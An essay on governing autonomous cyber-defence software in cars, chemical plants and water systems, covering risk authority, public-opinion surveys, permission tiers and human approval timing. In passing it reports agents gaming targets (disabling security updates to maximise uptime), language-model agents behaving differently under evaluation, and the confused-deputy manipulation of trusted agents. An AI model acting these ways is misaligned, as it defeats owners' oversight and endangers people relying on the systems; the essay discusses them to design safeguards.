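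A legislature, or a regulator acting under its laws, has the best claim to impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. It can also bind every competitor, so no owner gains by accepting more danger. But it works slowly and knows little about individual sites. For example, a national rule requiring a shutdown whenever an attack is likely would suit many chemical plants but could leave a city without water.

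Users have a good claim to decide about risks to themselves, but a car's cyber-defence setting also affects the driver behind, who did not choose it. For shared services, individual choice is impossible because a town cannot run its pumps under a different rule for each resident.

The people at risk will suffer if the rule is wrong, and they may know things the owner does not, such as which neighbour needs a steady water supply for dialysis at home. But giving them the final say would be difficult because their interests often conflict. Residents who would breathe a toxic release want a plant to shut down, while patients who depend on its oxygen want it to keep running. A group that pays nothing for precautions also has little reason to stop asking for more.

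### What people want from driverless cars

The best-known evidence on what the public wants concerns unavoidable crashes involving self-driving cars. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* the following year, reported six online surveys of US residents, each with between 182 and 451 participants.

In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian. People were much less keen to buy such a car. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised deaths was 19 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers.

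They did not want the government to require the sacrifice either. Average support for legally enforcing it stayed below the midpoint of the scale. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 without regulation and 21 with it.

Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that regulation might be necessary but might also lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars. In an invented example, driverless cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and a rule on sacrificing passengers would prevent 10 more. The rule would cause more deaths than it prevented if it put off more than about one buyer in a thousand. The researchers added that the issue was very new to the public and that these attitudes might not last.

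A strict rule could likewise discourage a small utility from installing defence software. But the car buyers were protecting their own lives, whereas a plant's owner would mostly be protecting its money. The buyers' dislike of regulation is therefore weak evidence of what the plant's neighbours would want.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports a much larger online survey, which collected 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each screen showed a crash with two possible outcomes, and visitors clicked on the one they preferred. The scenarios differed in nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians.

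The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than elderly ones. This preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a mostly Latin American group. It conflicts with the German commission's rules, which prohibit distinctions based on age.

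Software that cannot tell who is in a building can make little use of age, but the preference for saving more lives is relevant. HEAVENS, the carmakers' scoring method, gives a crash the same safety score whether it kills one person or ten, and few of these respondents would probably accept that. Neither study measured how much money people would give up to prevent a death, so neither can supply the weight an owner needs.

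*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022) included prices in a survey of 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan. The British respondents would have needed a discount of about £10,700 to find a car that always saved pedestrians as appealing as one that saved the greatest number of people. The Japanese respondents would have paid about £4,180 extra for the car that always saved pedestrians. These figures show what a crash setting is worth to someone who may be inside the car, so they don't measure the value of a stranger's life.

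The study also provides the best argument for letting users choose. About 77% of the British respondents were likely to buy at least one of three versions of a driverless car, which saved the occupants, the pedestrians or the greatest number. That share fell to 47% if every car had to protect its occupants. In Japan, it fell from 79% to 60% if every car had to protect pedestrians. If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, the extra sales from offering a choice could save more lives than requiring the best single setting.

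### Why critics doubt that surveys should set policy

One complaint about the Moral Machine is that its respondents were self-selected. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) reports that most of those who gave their details were under 30, with more men than women. This skew may matter less than it seems, because Awad and colleagues found that age, gender, income, education, politics and religion had very little effect on the answers, and none of them reversed a preference.

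The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. When Takaguchi and colleagues asked the British respondents to imagine that a young relative would often ride in the car, the share choosing to protect occupants rose from 23% to 57%. When the relative would often be a pedestrian, the share choosing to protect pedestrians rose from 23% to 50%. An owner who commissioned a survey on shutdowns could probably get the answer they wanted by describing either a worker's family or a factory closure.

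Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, raise a more basic objection to basing policy on surveys alone. Many people would favour their own ethnic group in a survey, and a government should ignore that preference however strong it is. Policy that simply follows the majority can also sacrifice a minority, such as the few households downwind of a plant. The paper quotes the philosopher John Harris, who called it "outrageous in the extreme" to let sampled preferences decide who dies.

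They still think policymakers should use public attitudes, because moral theories disagree and philosophers' intuitions can be biased too. They propose a deliberative process that looks for agreement between attitudes, behaviour and ethical principles, and gives public opinion more influence where reasonable people disagree. For a water utility, this process would give considerable weight to residents' views on how many hours without water they would accept to avoid a poisoning risk, but not to a preference for reconnecting richer districts first.

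Savulescu and colleagues also oppose letting each driver choose a setting, because many would put their own families' safety ahead of other people's. But in the later Anglo-Japanese study, Savulescu and his co-authors favour choice, at least while driverless cars are new. They suggest that governments could begin with personal settings and impose a common one after most human-driven cars have gone.

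Respondents may also misjudge what is safe. According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, people in one survey preferred a car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, even when this did not give the best outcome. Stopping in lane seems sensible on a quiet street but not in the middle lane of a motorway.

Recent research has moved towards more ordinary decisions. *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Moral Machine for its simple choices and its resemblance to a game. The researchers showed everyday traffic scenes to lay people and 457 professional ethicists, varying the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed the rules and whether there was a collision. The ethicists tended to agree even though they held different moral theories, which suggests that a panel of experts might be able to agree on some routine settings.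 But the researchers recruited the ethicists through one bioethics journal and deliberately left out life-and-death choices, where agreement is probably harder. They favour combining lay people's intuitions with the judgement of ethicists, policymakers, engineers and drivers.

### How power companies decide who loses electricity

Emergency power cuts are a useful precedent because engineers already choose in advance whom an automatic system will harm. If demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls, and a large enough fall can black out the whole system. Grid operators can order companies to disconnect customers, which is called load shedding. Automatic equipment also disconnects selected circuits when the frequency drops too far, because there may be no time to ask anyone for approval.

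In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT decides how much demand to cut, and the companies that run the transmission and distribution lines decide where, using plans that aim to spare critical customers. Because these companies cut power by circuit, they normally protect a hospital by exempting its whole circuit, so homes that happen to be on that circuit keep their power too.

The system failed badly in February 2021, when extreme cold disabled nearly half the generating capacity that Texas needed at its winter peak. According to FERC and NERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), the preliminary findings of a federal regulator and the body responsible for grid reliability, ERCOT ordered the first 1,000 megawatts of cuts at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February and had reached 20,000 by 7 p.m. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) reports that cuts across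 Texas and neighbouring regions peaked at 23,418 megawatts, the largest deliberate disconnection in US history.

Investigators concluded that ERCOT was right to order the cuts, but the lists of critical customers were incomplete. Most of the gas production and processing sites they surveyed were not listed and had no other protection. Many Texas power stations burn gas, and gas sites need electricity to produce it, so some of the cuts reduced the fuel supply to power stations when the grid was already short of power. ERCOT had not expected this, according to *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*, a summary by the Minnesota utilities association MMUA.

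The cuts were only part of the cause. Sixty per cent of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems already had them by 14 February, before anyone had ordered a cut, and frozen equipment caused more generator failures than fuel shortages did. Nobody knows how much gas production the cuts stopped, because the missing sites had never been identified as critical and the weather was bringing down power lines at the same time.

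Sharing the burden also failed. Companies normally rotate cuts so that no district goes without power for long. But at the worst point, they had to cut 28% of peak demand while keeping another 25% in reserve for the automatic system and sparing the critical customers. That left too few circuits to rotate. Some companies used the reserved circuits, which weakened the protection against a total blackout. The cuts lasted nearly three days. About 4.5 million Texans lost power, according to FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities*. More than 200 people died in the storm, though the power cuts did not cause all of those deaths.

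The companies that held the lists knew their own circuits, but they needed gas producers to tell them which sites depended on mains power. A factory owner could make the same mistake with defence software by carefully protecting the factory's workers but never asking who relies on the oxygen it produces. The list also has to work in an event much larger than usual, such as an attack on every plant that runs the same controller.

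### A workable division of authority

No candidate is strong enough in every respect to decide alone, but their strengths complement each other reasonably well. Public bodies could set a minimum safety standard, and vendors could disclose their default values. Owners could consult the people exposed to the risk and set the values for each site above that minimum. Under this proposal, owners' existing legal duties would still apply.

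The public minimum should limit the danger to people and let the site choose how to respond. For the chemical plant, it might cap the annual risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for each worker and 1 in 10,000 for each neighbour, and require a disproportion factor of at least 3. It should count deaths on and off the site, whether caused by the attack or by the defence's own actions.

The owner would then supply the facts about its site, such as who works near the vessel and what a shutdown costs. It could choose a factor stricter than 3 but not a looser one. Its security staff and safety engineers would both approve the figures, and a senior manager would sign them, so that a named person has accepted the result.

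Along with the list of weights, vendors should explain what the scores leave out, such as the water level in the KTH system, and whether the software changes its own weights, as REACT does. An owner can act on this information without understanding the code.

Consultation would work best with questions that people can answer from experience, such as how many needless interruptions they would accept to stop one real attack. The owner should ask workers, neighbours and dependent customers, and ask again when the process or the software changes. It should publish its reasons when it rejects what they say.

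There are good arguments against this arrangement. Owners may do no more than the minimum, particularly where margins are thin. Small utilities may lack the staff to work out site values and keep the vendor's defaults instead, though a regulator could publish reference values for common types of site. Splitting the decision also lets each party blame another after an accident, unless the owner keeps a record of who set each number.

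Disclosure could also help attackers provoke a shutdown. Vendors could publish which harms their software counts and how it ranks them, but give the precise triggers only to owners, regulators and auditors. Neighbours would then have to trust that someone had checked the triggers.

The hardest problem is the minimum, because an owner could evade a ceiling by assuming fewer attacks. A regulator could set the attack rate for each type of site and revise it every year as new evidence came in. The regulator's figure might well be wrong, but the owner could no longer choose the assumption that saves it the most money.

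## Deciding which actions the system may take without asking

Even with an agreed rule for comparing lives with money, someone must still decide which responses the software may carry out by itself. An owner could reasonably let it block a suspicious laptop at three in the morning but want a person to decide whether to stop a city's water pumps, so a single level of autonomy for the whole system is not enough. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (Malatji, 2025) describes three levels (assisted, augmented and fully autonomous) and links them to an organisation's maturity, the complexity of the task and the appetite for risk. Nobody has yet tested the scheme in live use. Maturity also does not justify full autonomy for every action, since even a very experienced utility has pumps that software should not stop on its own.

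Each action should have its own permission, and four types cover most cases. The software carries out an automatic action at once and reports it afterwards. A supervisor or driver can cancel or reverse an action that is automatic with a right to stop it (human on the loop). The software prepares an action that needs approval, then waits for a person to agree (human in the loop). The software may never carry out a forbidden action, although a person may still do so by other means.

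### Five questions about each action

The owner should first consider the worst harm the action could do to people if a false alarm triggered it at a bad time, as would happen if an attacker provoked the response.

The next consideration is reversibility, which depends on how long the action takes to undo and whether anyone can undo the harm done in the meantime. Unblocking a connection takes seconds. An operator can cancel a plant shutdown just as quickly, but the batch is already lost and the restart may take days. Owners should time the reversal on their own equipment. For instance, a network switch that has cut off its own management connection stays cut off until somebody walks over to it.

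The time available determines whether asking a person is realistic. Approval can work only if:

Time to reach a supervisor + time to check the alarm + time for the response to take effect < time until the attack does harm

Suppose an attack takes 16 minutes, as in the Booz Allen test, and the detector takes ten minutes to raise an alarm. Contacting the supervisor takes another two minutes, and isolating the network takes one. That leaves the supervisor three minutes for checking, and whether that is enough time to judge well is a separate question.

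A mild response requires much less confidence in the alarm than a drastic one. If only deaths are counted, a response is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds the deaths the response would add divided by the deaths it would prevent if the alarm were real. On the earlier figures for the invented chemical plant, isolating the control network is worthwhile above a chance of about 1 in 750, but a shutdown is better than isolation only above about 1 in 60.

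Last comes the number of people affected, including customers, neighbours and the users of every other machine that might respond at the same moment.

Taking the five answers in order works better than scoring them and adding them up, because in a sum a quick reversal could cancel out a possible death. If an action cannot hurt anyone and staff can undo it quickly, it can be automatic even on a weak alarm. If an action could hurt someone and there is time to ask, it normally needs approval. If there is no time, the software may act alone only on a strong alarm and only where the attack would probably hurt more people than the response. An action goes on the forbidden list if its worst case is about as bad as the attack's and a safer response exists.

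### Nine actions in a car, a plant and a city

The entries below are illustrative judgements, which a real owner would replace with measurements.

| Action | Worst result if the alarm is false | Time to undo | Time before attack does harm | Alarm needed | People affected | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Car:** block messages from the entertainment system to the brakes and steering | Driver loses a convenience | Seconds | Seconds | Weak | One car | Automatic |
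| **Car:** isolate the driver-assistance computer at speed | Crash if the driver is not ready | Seconds, unless it crashes | Seconds | Strong | One car and those nearby | Automatic, driver can stop it |
| **Car:** stop in a motorway lane | Fatal collision from behind | Too late once hit | Seconds | None is enough | One car and those behind | Forbidden |
| **Plant:** isolate the control network | Operator error while running by hand | Under an hour | Minutes | Moderate | Workers, perhaps neighbours | Automatic, supervisor can stop it |
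| **Plant:** shut down the process | Accident during the restart | Days | Minutes | Strong | Workers, neighbours, customers | Approval needed |
| **Plant:** change or switch off the safety system | Explosion with nothing to prevent it | Unknown | Minutes | None is enough | Workers and neighbours | Forbidden |
| **City:** block an unknown computer from the pump network | A contractor loses access | Seconds | Minutes | Weak | Very few | Automatic |
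| **City:** hold the disinfectant dose at its last checked setting | Dose drifts as the flow changes | Minutes | Minutes to hours | Moderate | One district | Automatic, supervisor can stop it |
| **City:** stop the water pumps | No water for hospitals or fires | Hours | Minutes to hours | Strong | Whole city | Approval needed |

In the car, nobody at a remote centre can approve an action within seconds, so only the driver could intervene. The software should warn the driver and check for hands on the wheel before it isolates the driver-assistance computer. If the driver is not ready, the software can respond more mildly by limiting how hard the computer can brake or steer. A car with no driver needs a second, independent computer that can take it to the side of the road.

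Forbidding the software to stop a car in a motorway lane rules out what would be the best choice in some rare attacks. The owner accepts that risk because the software has other options and because, without the rule, false alarms would leave cars standing in traffic every day.

Waiting for permission to isolate the plant's network isn't worth the risk, even though there might be time to ask. The supervisor may be at the far end of the site, and a needless isolation costs little and adds very little danger. A sensible compromise is for the system to isolate the network after a two-minute countdown that anyone in the control room can cancel. A shutdown takes days to reverse and may cut off a hospital's oxygen, so the system should get a person's approval first. It can wait for that approval because the plant's separate safety system will still act within seconds if the pressure gets too high.

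The city can block unknown computers automatically only if no machine on the owner's list of essential equipment can count as unknown. Otherwise an attacker could get the pumps' computer blocked by forging an address. If an essential machine has been taken over, a person should decide whether to block it. Stopping the pumps is not on the forbidden list, because it may be the right response if poisoned water is already on its way to people's homes.

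### What official guidance and policy papers propose

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *One does not simply defend agentically*, its advice on automated defence, in September 2026. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, opens it with a security researcher's maxim that "all defensive problems are political problems". An attacker mostly needs to know whether a technique works, but a defender also needs the agreement of everyone whose service might break.

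According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the advice includes a framework for estimating the risk of defensive actions and finding the lowest-risk ones to automate. Often these are tasks in which the software advises a person without changing the system. By that standard, even the two fully automatic actions in the table would need a good justification.

Chismon also wants more research on how to prove that a "low-risk" action is low-risk. One of his examples is using AI to analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect. This is hard to prove. At a water utility, for example, a month of logs could miss a contractor who connects once a quarter to recalibrate the pumps, and a block that seemed harmless would then lock the contractor out.

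Guidance published in May 2026 is stricter. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by ASD's ACSC (Australia's cyber security centre) and agencies in the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and says designers or operators, not the AI, should decide when an action needs approval. The agent must also get approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system. The KTH agent mostly resets a water tank's controls, so under this guidance it would need approval for most of what it does.

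The guidance mainly concerns agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in IT environments. Some of its advice suits machinery poorly. It recommends that an uncertain agent should by default stop and consult a human reviewer. That is sensible when the agent is about to delete records, but waiting for a reviewer does not protect a driver whose brakes are under attack. The guidance does not discuss separate physical safety systems. On governing AI in industrial settings, it refers readers to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners issued in December 2025.

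Yazdinejad and colleagues base their proposal on power grids and give the software more freedom. Under their four principles, the software acts within preset limits, hands over to a person at certain thresholds, keeps records that outsiders can check, and follows arrangements agreed with neighbouring operators and countries. The limits, which they call an autonomy envelope, are a list of permitted actions, a list of equipment the software may never alter, a time limit on each action, and a fallback for when sensors fail or confidence drops.

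Their rule for involving a person is short enough to write on a card. The software must escalate and restrict its own actions if any one of these is true:

- the time exceeds its limit
- confidence in the assessment is below a minimum
- the estimated risk is above a maximum
- the effect on other operators is above a maximum

The rule is cautious because any one condition is enough to trigger escalation. If the minimum confidence were 50%, a plant whose alarms are right 9% of the time would escalate nearly all of them. A supervisor could cope with about a dozen a year but might not cope with a dozen a day from a fleet, so Yazdinejad and colleagues want owners to measure how often the software escalates needlessly and how often it fails to escalate.

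In their grid proposal, Yazdinejad and colleagues would let software isolate part of a network by itself, provided it stays within the thresholds. The May guidance would probably treat cutting off a plant's control network as a high-impact action that needs approval first. The grid proposal seems the better model for a process that can hurt people within minutes, as long as operators are present to take over. For an office network, the stricter May guidance has little downside.

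The grid proposal is less clear about deception, such as feeding an intruder false data. It lists deception both as a permitted automatic action and as one that must trigger escalation. An owner who copied the two lists into software would have to choose which one applies to deception.

### Limits on how often, how long and how many

A permission should depend on conditions at the moment of action. The May guidance describes agents that check their access rights only at start-up and keep relying on the result after it is out of date. Similarly, a car's defence software could be permitted to isolate a computer while the car is parked and still have that permission on the motorway. Defence software should check conditions such as speed, tank levels and whether an operator is present each time it acts.

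Automatic actions should also expire. If the software holds a disinfectant dose steady for an hour and nobody renews the order, it should alert the duty supervisor and switch to a fallback the water engineers have chosen. There should also be a limit on how often the software can repeat an action without approval. The first isolation in a week could be automatic, but the third could need approval, because repeated alarms may mean the detector is faulty or somebody is provoking the response. If the attack is real, waiting for approval helps the attacker, so the supervisor has to be available.

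A limit on how many cars the system may act on at once without asking protects against a mistake that spreads. The hypothetical fleet of 10,000 cars has about 12 false alarms a day. If each response lasts ten minutes and all 12 fall within two hours of rush-hour traffic, an average of one car is responding at any moment in that period. Ten cars responding at once would almost never happen by chance, so it would suggest a real attack, a provoked response or a faulty update.

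Once ten cars are responding, the remaining cars could keep blocking entertainment messages but would need approval from the security centre to isolate driver assistance. If the attack is real, the eleventh car is less well protected. The owner has to weigh that danger against the risk of thousands of drivers losing automatic braking at once because of one bad update. The limit also fails if an attacker cuts the cars' connection to the centre.

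Every approval rule needs a default for when nobody answers. An attacker who cuts the supervisor's line can bring about a shutdown if silence counts as consent, or gain time if it counts as refusal. At the plant, the best default is probably to keep the network isolated, sound an alarm on site and leave any shutdown to the operators or the safety system.

### Keeping the safety system out of reach

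Yazdinejad and colleagues say the software may never automatically alter a power grid's protection relays or the safety logic in programmable controllers "except under emergency authority". They do not define that authority. Because attacks are emergencies, a loosely worded exception could apply whenever the defence is running. An owner who wants such an exception should require a named person to turn a physical key to activate it.

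A list of forbidden actions alone also gives weaker protection than separating the defence software from the safety controllers. If a network connects the two, anyone who takes over the software can reach the controllers. The May guidance describes a related weakness, the "confused deputy", in which an outsider with few rights manipulates a trusted agent into doing something the outsider could not do directly. The Triton attackers had to find their own way to a refinery's safety controllers, but defence software with write access to such controllers would give later attackers an easier route.

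The software can still monitor the safety system. It could receive readings through a one-way link, which carries data out but no commands back in, and warn operators if the safety controllers' settings change. Many safety controllers also have a key switch that blocks reprogramming, and the software could check the switch's position.

Triggering the safety system, unlike altering it, cannot disable any protection, although it can cause a needless shutdown. The owner could therefore allow the software to trigger an emergency stop with approval. The wire from the software to the safety system should carry only the signal that an operator's emergency stop button sends.

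Cars and city services often have fewer independent safeguards. Many traffic signals have a separate circuit that prevents green lights in conflicting directions, and the defence software should have no access to it. A small pumping station may have nothing comparable. Where no independent safeguard exists, the owner has a much weaker case for allowing automatic actions that affect the physical process, and fitting a mechanical valve may do more good than refining the software's permissions.

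### Evidence to demand before an action becomes automatic

The owner should begin with a hazard analysis of the action. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for accidents caused by interactions between parts that each work as designed. Analysts map who or what controls each part of the system, then ask how each command could cause harm if it is missing when needed, given when dangerous, given too early or too late, or stopped too soon or continued too long.

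For the command to isolate a plant's network, the analysts might find that:

- the software does not isolate a controller that an attacker already runs
- it isolates the network while operators are switching between two cooling pumps
- it acts after the attacker has changed the temperature settings, which then stay in force
- it reconnects the network before anyone has checked the controllers

Each finding becomes a condition on the permission or a reason to refuse it. This kind of analysis would probably have shown that REACT, the car system, lacks an injury term, because the second finding is a case where the response itself does harm.

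The next step is to test the system on a replica. The May guidance recommends isolated test environments and staged attacks. It also recommends checking for agents that meet a target in unintended ways. Its example is an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. Defence software that scores downtime as a cost could fail in the same way by leaving an infected machine running.

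Tests on a replica prove little unless there are many of them. If a run of tests produces no failures, the failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3 divided by the number of tests. Showing that an action goes dangerously wrong less than once in 1,000 uses therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and a limit of once in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A simulation can run that many, but a physical test rig usually cannot. The result applies only to the kinds of attack tested. The May guidance warns that agents built on language models may also behave differently when under evaluation.

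In the next stage, the software monitors the real plant and only recommends actions. This trial shows how it handles faulty sensors, maintenance work and other things the replica left out. A single site produces little data, though. The invented plant has about 11 alarms a year, only one of which would be a real attack. Even if every recommendation in a year were harmless, the true share of dangerous ones could still be as high as 24%. Vendors could pool results from a hundred similar plants, which would supply over a thousand alarms a year, and owners could add staged attacks.

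If the trial goes well, the owner can widen the permission gradually. The NCSC plans to build its national defence programme, Cyber Shield, in stages. AI systems will first look for weaknesses and threats, then make automated repairs, and later detect and contain breaches under the control of each system's owner, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*. A water utility might start with one pumping station during the day shift, when a crew is nearby, and add nights and other stations later. It should write down beforehand which results would justify the next step and which would lead it to withdraw the permission. Otherwise it may mistake a few months without attacks for success.

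The owner also needs to show that staff can undo the software's actions and restore an earlier version of it. Staff should practise this with the network down, because withdrawing the faulty CrowdStrike update did not repair the machines it had already crashed. The NCSC also wants an emergency shutdown for AI agents, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. For defence software on machinery, the owner has to decide what happens to the blocks and isolations in force when somebody switches the software off, because the attacker gets back in if they all vanish at once.

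Software that keeps learning also needs retesting. The owner can freeze it between updates and repeat the replica tests for each new version, but it will then adapt more slowly to new attacks.

Finally, staff must be able to run the process by hand, and an exercise will show how much they can handle. If a utility's crews can reach only three of its twelve pumping stations within two hours, the software should not isolate more than three at a time without approval. Staff lose this ability without practice, so the owner should repeat the exercise every year and after any cut in crew numbers.

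### Whether tight limits leave the defence too slow

This caution could leave the defence slower than the attack. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout argues in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that security teams working at human speed will struggle against machine-speed attacks. Chismon expects the threat from AI-enabled attacks to grow and concedes that autonomous defence "might struggle to keep up unless we approach things differently". Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's November 2026 statement *Cyber chief*.

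The objection is correct for the actions that need approval, because a plant that waits for a supervisor will sometimes shut down too late, and somebody may die. But a drastic response is rarely the only way to keep pace with an attack. In the table, the software blocks connections and isolates networks without waiting, and only actions that could themselves hurt many people need approval. Ferguson, whose company sells security products, warns that in industrial and medical systems the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack. An attacker who breaks a pump by mistake loses very little, so defenders need a lower error rate than attackers do.

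Owners can also slow the attacker down by fixing basic security weaknesses, which doesn't require giving any software more autonomy. In November 2026, the NCSC issued advice on tools that use AI agents to automate attacks. These tools mostly exploit default passwords, leaked credentials and misconfigured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The NCSC expects AI-based defence to become the best answer eventually but wants organisations to fix these weaknesses first.

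One of its suggestions is to plant decoys, such as false login details, where no legitimate user would go. A decoy wastes an attacking agent's time and sets off an alarm that is very likely to be right, which can justify a stronger response from the software. In the earlier timing example, the supervisor had three minutes to check an alarm. If decoys and better network barriers doubled the length of the attack from 16 minutes to 32, and the detector took no longer, the supervisor would have 19 minutes.

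This does not help a car at 110 km/h or a grid relay that has to act within milliseconds. Their owners have to rely on automatic actions with narrow limits and on protection that no network message can switch off. Plants could end up in the same position if attacks get much faster. If new tests showed that attackers needed five minutes instead of 16, the supervisor in the example would have no time to check, because the detector alone takes ten. The owner would then need a faster detector, an automatic shutdown or another relief valve, and until one of those was in place, the plant would be running with an approval step that could not work.

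## When a human check helps and when it fails

People can control defence software by approving each action, by watching it and stopping or reversing what it does, or by setting its rules beforehand and revising them after an incident. Approval has to fit into the time before the attack does harm, as in the earlier formula. A right to stop has a different time limit:

Time to notice the response + time to judge it + time to reverse it < time until the response does lasting harm

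Giving operators the right to stop an action works when the system isolates a plant's control network, because they can reverse that within the hour. It doesn't work for a shutdown, which ruins the batch at once. Rules set beforehand take up no time during an attack, but they cover only situations someone anticipated.

### Time to check an alarm

The plant's timings below come from the earlier example based on the 16-minute Booz Allen attack. The others are invented.

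| | Car at 110 km/h | Chemical plant | City water |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time until the attack does harm | 4 seconds | 16 minutes | 2 hours |
| Detecting the attack | 1 second | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Reaching a person who can act | 5 seconds | 2 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Carrying out the response | Under 1 second | 1 minute | 30 minutes |
| Left for checking the alarm | None | 3 minutes | 55 minutes |

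A car moving at about 30 metres a second travels 60 metres during a two-second handover to the driver, 150 metres in five seconds and 300 metres in ten. Nobody can take over the steering in traffic and judge at the same time whether a message on the car's internal network is malicious. If the attacker can override the steering wheel, a handover achieves nothing. Rules set in advance therefore have to govern those first seconds, although the driver may be able to reverse a mistake later.

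At the plant, the supervisor has three minutes, which is enough for one phone call. The supervisor could ask an operator beside the vessel to read a mechanical gauge, which an attacker cannot falsify over the network. If the operator doesn't answer, there may be no time to try anyone else. The water utility has time to call an engineer and test the water by hand, so approval is realistic there even at night.

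### How many alarms one person can check

Enough time to check one alarm is not enough if twenty arrive together. The workload is the number of alarms in a shift multiplied by the minutes each one takes. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, found that analysts at a university security centre took a median of 11.5 minutes, including interruptions, to close an alert with help from an AI assistant. The table applies that figure to the invented plant and car fleet.

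| Case | Alarms | Minutes of checking | Share of one person's time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chemical plant, whole year | 11.5 | 132 | Almost none |
| 10,000 cars, alarms spread over an eight-hour shift | 12 | 138 | 29% |
| 10,000 cars, all alarms in a two-hour rush | 12 | 138 | 115% |
| 40,000 cars, alarms spread over an eight-hour shift | 48 | 552 | 115% |

One person can handle the smaller fleet's alarms on an average day but falls behind if they all come in the rush hour. The plant's supervisor, by contrast, gets too little practice, at little more than two hours a year.

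A real attack could raise far more alarms than a busy rush hour. If 1,000 cars raised an alarm at once, checking them separately would take 24 eight-hour shifts. The security centre would therefore have to make one decision for the whole group, and a mistake would affect all 1,000 cars.

Waymo, a robotaxi company, had a surge of this kind when a blackout darkened traffic signals in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that this is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The surge in requests created a backlog, and the resulting delays added to the congestion. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, says that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40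 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

Waymo had its cars pull over and park, and later began updating their software to give them more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. The blackout was not a cyber-attack, but a fleet's cyber defence could fail in the same way if a single event caused many cars to request human help at once. An owner who staffs for the average day will have too few people to handle such an event.

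### Kott's argument against stepping in

Alexander Kott, who led the NATO work on autonomous defence agents, thinks a person who steps in during a fast incident is likely to make things worse. He compares this to a passenger grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car when a pedestrian appears in the road. Someone who has driven less since buying the car is probably slower and less alert than the software. Kott thinks stepping in is even less likely to help in cyber defence, because people are reasonably good at driving but cannot follow huge volumes of data about events that last a fraction of a second.

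Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Defense Introduces Risk* that by the time people have found and repaired a breach, the damage may already be done. A person who intervenes could also undo a response halfway through. For example, if the software is disconnecting three infected computers in turn and a supervisor reconnects the first because it looks healthy, the attacker can use that computer to get back in.

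Kott would keep people involved in designing and supervising the software. Before installation, designers choose its goals, decision criteria and training examples, and test how it behaves. Once it is running, supervisors watch it and, after careful thought, change its goals or constraints or give it more training examples. They can do this while the software continues to work, but they do not interfere with a response in progress.

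His argument is convincing for the car in the table, which has no time for a check, but the analogy applies only to the moment when the pedestrian appears. Robotaxi companies still use people for slower decisions, as Waymo did during the blackout. In the Cruise accident described earlier, the taxi had already stopped when its software made it pull over, dragging the woman who was underneath. The taxi no longer needed to act within a second, and a person checking the cameras before it moved again might have prevented the worst injuries.

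An opinion article in SecurityWeek uses the same analogy to argue for human oversight, comparing a system without it to putting your family in a driverless car with no steering wheel or brake pedal. This argument is also weak, since a brake pedal helps only a passenger who has time to use it. Kott's point about lost driving skill is as much a reason to make supervisors practise as to exclude them. Hardly any defence software has faced a real attack on physical equipment, so there is also little evidence yet that it makes better decisions than a plant operator.

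The argument also has a military origin. Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, describes a battlefield where the enemy jams communications or soldiers keep radio silence to avoid detection. He expects human control to be "often impossible" there, and weighs the agent's mistakes against the death or destruction the enemy would cause if the agent did nothing. A staffed chemical plant, by contrast, has telephones and people on site, and if only 9% of its alarms are real, doing nothing usually causes no harm. Even on the battlefield, Kott wants a human controller to be able to direct the agent when communications allow, and he suggests that humans might keep direct control of decisions about specific destructive actions.

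The argument depends on people being too slow to respond, so slow attacks weaken it further. Kott accepts that a remote security centre can work alongside the agent and must step in if malware overwhelms the agent. He wants a clear procedure for handing responsibility between the two so that they do not interfere with each other.

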